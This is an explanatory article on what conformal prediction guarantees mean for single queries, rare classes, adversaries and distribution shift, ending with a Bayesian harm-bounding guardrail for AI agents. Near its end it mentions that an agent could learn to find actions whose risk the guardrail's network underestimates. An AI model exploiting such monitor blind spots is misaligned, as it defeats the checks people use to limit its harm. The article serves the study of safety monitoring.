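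### Why a single prompt has no guarantee

The 63% for the shingles answer applies to a band of prompts as a whole, just as a fixed 90% level applies to a whole group. The 63% guarantee would still hold if the filter always succeeded for 63% of the prompts in the band and always failed for the rest.

With narrower bands and more groups, each average covers fewer prompts, but the bound for rare inputs still applies. Suppose a prompt makes up 0.001% of all queries and has a stated probability of 63%. About 97.7% of calibration sets with 2,354 examples do not contain it, so they cannot show whether the model's claims in its answer are all false. If a filter had to be correct with its stated probability at every prompt and for every data distribution, it would therefore delete the whole answer to this prompt at least 60% of the time, even if every claim in it were true.

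The same calculation gives at least 87% at a fixed level of 90%. A filter can avoid these deletions by reporting a probability close to zero for such prompts, but that would give the user no information about the answer.

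## What the guarantees say about a single query to an AI predictor

When a medical AI system returns a prediction set marked "90% coverage", the 90% is the method's success rate over many questions and many calibration sets. Someone who asks one question cannot conclude that the set they receive has a 90% chance of containing the true answer. For example, a method with 90% marginal coverage can output an empty set, which never contains the answer, or a set of all possible answers, which always does.

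Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, lists misreadings she found in papers on medical uses. One comes from a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends conformal prediction because it can produce "personalized measures of uncertainty". She suspects that people confuse using a patient's details to build the set with having correct coverage for patients with those details. She also criticizes sceptics who make the opposite mistake and reject all conformal methods because the simplest one has only marginal coverage.

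### What a provider can truthfully say

| Guarantee | True statement | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Over many calibration sets and questions, at least 90% of the sets contain the true answer | This set contains the true answer with probability 90% |
| Group-conditional | The same is true of questions from women | It is also true of every kind of woman |
| Local | The same is true on average over questions near a chosen centre | It is true of this exact question |
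| Varying level | Of the answers with a stated probability near 63%, about 63% are fully correct | This answer is fully correct with probability 63% |

A reader asked Hullman whether a doctor may at least say that a patient "cannot be classified" at 90% confidence when the prediction set contains both possible labels. Hullman replied that this is fine as long as nobody takes it to mean we know the true probability for this patient.

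If the level varies, the rule that sets it also has to be part of the calibrated procedure. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, warn that the guarantee no longer holds if a user changes the level after finding the sets too large. Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses, and its probabilities are random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each patient, the doctor lowers the level until only one diagnosis remains and reports that level. With a large calibration set, the reported levels average 75%, but the remaining diagnosis is right only half the time.

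Sarkar and Kuchibhotla propose a confidence band for the whole distribution of scores, so that a user can choose one level from the data and apply it to new cases. The band would not help the doctor who chooses a new level for each patient, because the guarantee then fails even if the doctor knows the distribution exactly.

People also usually ask more than one question. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if m questions are drawn independently from the calibration population, the probability that all m sets contain the true answer is at least (1−α)ᵐ, and usually approaches this value as the calibration set grows. For ten questions at 90% coverage, this lower bound is 35%. With only 19 calibration examples, the probability is about 42%, because all ten sets share one threshold and so tend to contain or miss the true answer together. A user who wants a 90% probability that all ten sets are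 right needs an α of about 1% for each set.

### One question, many groups

A provider faces the reference-class problem when choosing groups for calibration, and a patient faces it again when asking which coverage figure applies. Suppose coverage is 95% among smokers and 80% among patients over eighty, and the new patient is a smoker over eighty. If smokers over eighty make up 5% of smokers and 20% of patients over eighty, coverage among them can be anything from 0 to 100%, because they could account for all the misses in both groups or none of them.

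Both group figures are correct, and so is the overall figure, but there may be no data on smokers over eighty.

The choice also matters for decisions. A commenter on Hullman's post, who works with insurance claims, gives the example of ordering a biopsy for everyone whose predicted risk of a disease is at least 1%. This policy may find most cases in the population, but an invasive test may still not make sense for a particular patient.

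### Rare questions that matter

Marginal coverage allows any class of questions with probability at most α to have no coverage. Suppose one in 10,000 questions to a medical assistant concerns a dangerous combination of drugs. If the method failed on all of them, overall coverage would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. A random test sample of 10,000 questions would contain about one such question, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem.

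The provider can repair this by brute force, using the rule that marginal coverage of 1−αδ guarantees coverage of 1−α in every class with probability at least δ. For 90% coverage in a class of one in 10,000, the overall miscoverage must be at most

0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001.

A finite threshold then requires at least 1/0.00001 − 1 = 99,999 calibration examples. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest calibration score.

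The worst case requires a number this large. Suppose that questions about the drug combination always score higher than all others. About ten of the 99,999 examples come from this class, and the largest of their scores is the threshold. A new question from the class exceeds it with a probability of about 10%, so coverage in the class is about 90%, just meeting the target.

Raising coverage to include rare questions widens the intervals for everyone else. If errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every question, intervals with 99.999% coverage are about 2.7 times as wide as intervals with 90% coverage. If the rare questions have much larger errors, the shared threshold has to be large enough for those errors. A single mislabelled example with a huge score can also ruin the result by setting the threshold for all users.

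If the provider can recognize the class, separate calibration needs only nine labelled examples from it. Random sampling would take about 144,000 questions to have a 95% chance of finding nine, so it makes sense to search for them or commission them, provided they are representative of the class. Brute force has the advantage of also protecting classes of this size that nobody has thought of.

### Questions from an adversary

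All of these statements require the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions. An adversary who can experiment with the system can look for questions on which it fails and ask only those, in which case coverage is zero regardless of the size of the calibration set.

A milder version of this problem appears in tests on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to be difficult for image classifiers. Sharma and Dutta (2026) calibrated three models on ordinary photographs with a target of 90% coverage (*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*). On ImageNet-A, their coverage was 82%, 74% and 65%.

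Online methods can control the average error even against an adversary, if the user learns the true answer after each question. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1. After every miss, the method raises the threshold by γ(1−α), and after every success it lowers the threshold by γα. Over T questions, the threshold therefore changes by

γ × (number of misses − αT).

The threshold can only fall when it is above 1, because it then covers every answer, and can only rise when it is below 0, because it then covers none. It therefore stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1, and the share of misses differs from α by at most (1+γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, that limit is 2.1 percentage points, whatever the adversary asks.

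The average is over the sequence of questions, so all the misses may fall on the questions that matter most. The method also cannot adapt if nobody learns the true answers, which is common for questions to a language model.

### Questions selected because of the output

Users often act only on outputs that look promising. A doctor might follow up only patients with a large predicted benefit, and the errors may be concentrated among those patients. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug discovery dataset in which more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only the label "active" were wrong, although the target error rate was 1%. If the overall error rate was close to 1%, such sets made up at most about 3% of cases, so their errors hardly affected the average.

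The remedy is to calibrate only with examples that the same rule would have selected. If the doctor follows up every patient with a predicted fall of at least 10 mmHg, the calibration set should contain only past patients who meet that condition. This is Mondrian calibration with the selected patients as a category. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the argument to selection rules that depend on the whole dataset, as long as the order of the examples does not affect who is selected.

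Jin and Ren's method handles rules that compare several new cases, such as a doctor selecting the patient with the largest predicted benefit out of twenty. The method puts each calibration patient in the selected patient's place and checks whether the rule would have chosen that person too. It uses only the calibration patients who would have been chosen to set the threshold. With 1,000 calibration patients from the same population, that leaves about 95 on average. The resulting set covers the selected patient's true answer with probability at least 1−α.

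The method requires a selection rule that a computer can apply to the calibration data. A user who reads many answers and follows up on the ones that seem interesting has no such rule, so the method can't calibrate for those choices.

### Changing users

A system's users can change after calibration, for example when a hospital opens a clinic for older patients. If only the mix of inputs changes, the weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues restores coverage, but in practice the provider has to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs.

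Hullman describes two related misreadings. Some papers present the score as a detector of unusual patients, as if this made the method robust to a change in population. But the score measures how badly an answer fits the model's prediction, and calibration compares it only with scores from the old population. Other papers imply that newer methods remove the need for assumptions. Even the regression of Gibbs and colleagues, which she considers the least demanding, depends on the functions the user chooses.

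*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* bounds the loss of coverage without needing labels for the new data. The score of a new image's true label is unknown, but it must lie between the smallest and largest scores across all labels, which we can compute. Computing this range for many unlabelled images bounds the distribution of true-label scores, and therefore the coverage gap averaged over all values of α. The method then reweights the calibration data to make this bound as small as possible. The bound can be loose when the type of change in the data is unknown. A small average gap also does not ensure a small gap at the α in use.

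### Agents that change their own inputs

An AI agent's actions affect its later inputs. For example, an agent that deletes a file will later work in a system without that file. The agent's inputs are therefore not exchangeable with each other or with a calibration set from earlier runs.

A provider could calibrate on complete runs, treating each as one example. If the agent and the distribution of its tasks stay the same, the runs are exchangeable and coverage is guaranteed on average over runs, but not for a particular step or for runs that have already reached an unusual state.

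*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Prinster and colleagues (2024) that gives conformal guarantees for non-exchangeable data when the relevant joint distribution is specified. A provider may know how likely its agent is to choose each action, but would usually have to model how people and computer systems respond to those actions.

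### Class coverage on a new kind of image

Sharma and Dutta also show how an acceptable average can hide complete failures when the data change. They used the vision-language models CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. They calibrated on 25,000 ordinary photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested on sketches of the same classes, about 50 per class.

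With a target of 90%, coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three models. But between 10% and 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0% coverage. Sampling noise does not explain this. With 50 images per class, almost no class would fall below 70% if the method had 90% coverage in every class. Even on ordinary photographs, the lowest class coverage was about 20%.

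The next table gives the results for CLIP on sketches.

| Thresholds | Information about sketches | Coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, from photographs | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One per class, from photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| One per cluster of classes | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| One per class, from sketches | Labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

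Conf-OT adjusts the scores so that class frequencies match those in the calibration set. This almost restores overall coverage but doesn't improve coverage for the worst class, which only labelled sketches do. The remaining gap between 75% and 90% may not be a fault of the method, because the lowest of 1,000 noisy estimates would be well below 90% even if every class had 90% coverage.

A provider could not have identified the failing classes from any of the measures that Sharma and Dutta computed from photographs. Those measures had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with a class's coverage on sketches, compared with about 0.7 for the model's accuracy on sketches of that class. Sharma and Dutta note that a more complex predictor might do better.

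Raising the target to 99.9% increased coverage of CLIP's worst class to only 31%, and the average set then contained 453 labels. When each class makes up one in 1,000 images, this target guarantees nothing about any single class, even if the data don't change, because the 0.1% of images that the sets may miss could be an entire class. Larger models also had low coverage for some classes. The largest SigLIP model classified 73% of sketches correctly, but its coverage was below 70% for 11% of classes.

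These results concern image classifiers, and failing to cover a class does not necessarily harm a user. They also combine two problems, since some classes were already poorly covered before the change to sketches.

Difficult cases can be passed to a person. When Sharma and Dutta kept only images whose prediction sets had at most five labels, coverage of the retained images was between 88% and 90%, but the models answered only 47% to 74% of the images. Because the images were selected by the models' output, this coverage is observed, not guaranteed. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) presents a method that gives extra protection to disease classes at risk of low coverage. When the data changed from one collection of skin images to another, the method's coverage of the worst class among accepted cases averaged 97.0%, compared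 with 92.6% and 86.4% for two other methods. Its coverage is guaranteed only if the accepted cases in each protected class are exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the results on the new collection are also empirical.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Han and colleagues prove that without assumptions about how the new population differs from the old one, no amount of unlabelled data can replace labels from the new population. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and half of its scans are blurred. In one scenario, every patient with a certain disease has a sharp scan. In the other, half of the patients with the disease have blurred scans, which look like all the other blurred scans. The hospital has labelled scans from the old scanner and unlimited unlabelled scans from the new one, and both sets are identical in the two scenarios.

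A method that guarantees 90% coverage for the disease in both scenarios must list it for at least 80% of blurred scans, because covering every sharp scan accounts for only half of the cases. If the disease occurs only with sharp scans, listing it for blurred ones is unnecessary, but the method cannot avoid doing so without labels.

If only the frequency of each disease changes and scans of the same disease look the same as before, separate thresholds for each disease, set on the old data, remain valid. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) assume a limit on how far the inputs within each class can move. Using the classifier's own labels for the new data, they derive a lower bound on overall coverage that depends on this limit and on the classifier's loss. Such labels can lower coverage when the classifier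 fails on whole classes. When Sharma and Dutta used a model's own labels to set a threshold for each class, overall coverage on sketches fell to between 61% and 71%.

With labels from the new population, Han and colleagues can guarantee coverage in all K classes at once, with probability at least 1−δ over the labelled sample. Every class has a finite threshold if it has at least

ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(1−α)

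labelled examples, rounded up. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 74 examples per class with 60 classes and 101 per class with 1,000 classes, or 101,000 labels in total. In an experiment on recognizing human actions with 60 classes, the sets at 74 examples per class were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary separate calibration, which has no joint guarantee. At 149 examples they were 2.25 times as large.

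Estimating each threshold to within ε of its ideal value takes a number of examples per class proportional to ln(K)/ε². No method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can reduce this by more than a constant factor. Halving the permitted error therefore requires four times as many labels. If the provider cannot choose which cases to label, it must label more cases overall to get enough examples of rare classes.

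Their tests also show that separate thresholds set on old data have unpredictable effects. On corrupted photographs, these thresholds raised the lowest class coverage from 39% to 67%. When action recordings came from a different sensor, the lowest class coverage stayed near zero. When a model calibrated on sketches classified photographs, the thresholds raised the lowest class coverage from 46% to 62%, but they lowered average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 87% to 78% and almost tripled the size of the prediction sets.

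### A probability for each query

Bayesian prediction gives the user a probability for this particular question, which conformal prediction cannot do. It starts with a set of theories about how the data arise and a prior probability for each. Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well. The probability for the new question is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by these updated (posterior) probabilities. This method requires no exchangeable calibration set, but its result depends on the prior and on which theories are in the set.

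This dependence is strongest for unusual questions. Suppose two theories assign the same probability to all the data so far, but for a new prompt one predicts harm and the other does not. The ratio of their probabilities is then still the one set by the prior. The proof that coverage at every input is impossible uses pairs of distributions like these. A Bayesian method can still give an informative answer because its prior makes one of them much less likely.

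*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses posterior probabilities to bound the risk of an action before an AI system takes it. The paper compares candidate theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right. A majority vote could overrule the expert who correctly foresees harm, so the paper's rule relies on the most pessimistic expert who is still plausible.

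1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction β of the running total up to and including that theory.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts for the proposed action. Reject the action if this exceeds a chosen limit.

Suppose four theories had equal prior probabilities of 25%, and the data have changed these as follows.

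| Theory | Posterior probability | Running total | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 95% | 2% |
| C | 4.5% | 99.5% | 30% |
| D | 0.5% | 100% | 90% |

With β = 0.01, the rule drops only theory D, so the bound on the probability of harm is 30%. The weighted average is 3%. A guardrail with a limit of 10% would therefore block the action under the cautious rule and allow it under the average.

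If the true theory has prior probability p and β is less than δp, then with probability at least 1−δ the bound is correct at every time and for every possible action. In the example, β = 0.01 is less than δp = 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so this probability is at least 95%. This holds because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability does not increase on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never does, the posterior probability stays above δp, and therefore above β, so the rule keeps the true theory.

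The result does not require exchangeable data, so it applies to an agent whose actions affect its later observations. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that needs only one cautious theory, but the bound holds only after an unknown number of observations.

Both results assume that the set of theories is finite or countable and includes the true one, which must have a positive prior probability. If there are many theories, β has to be very small. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, β must be below 0.00005, so theories with little support can still block an action.

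Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward patterns, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With a small β, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With β close to 1, explosions were frequent. Values in between performed about as well as the weighted average. A low risk limit for each action also matters because risks accumulate. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 actions is about 93%.

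The calculation was exact in this game, but a real AI system would need a neural network to approximate the posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, including the danger that an agent learns to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Combining a probability model with conformal calibration

Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, argue that a conformal set is not a belief that a system can update with new evidence. One reason is that the set can change when nothing about the patient has changed. For the steady and variable patients of the earlier examples, the common interval extends 3.85 mmHg on either side of the prediction in a clinic where half the patients are steady, but only about 1.93 mmHg in a clinic where 90% are. A steady patient with the same record gets an interval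 half as wide in the second clinic, although the distribution of this patient's response is the same in both.

They therefore recommend using a probability model to propagate uncertainty through all stages of a system, including updates and decisions, and a conformal method as a final check before the output reaches the user. The probability model can also supply the score that the conformal method uses.

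With this arrangement, the provider can tell the person who asked that the method's sets contain the true answer for at least 90% of exchangeable questions, whether or not the model is right. The provider can also give a probability for this particular question, but that claim depends on the model being right. Past outcomes can show that such probabilities are wrong on average, but different sets of probabilities can pass this test. Suppose one model gives every patient a 20% risk, and another gives half of them 5% and the other half 35%. Both models can be calibrated on the same patients, and a patient who gets 20% from the first and 35% from the second has received two figures that are each correct for a different group.
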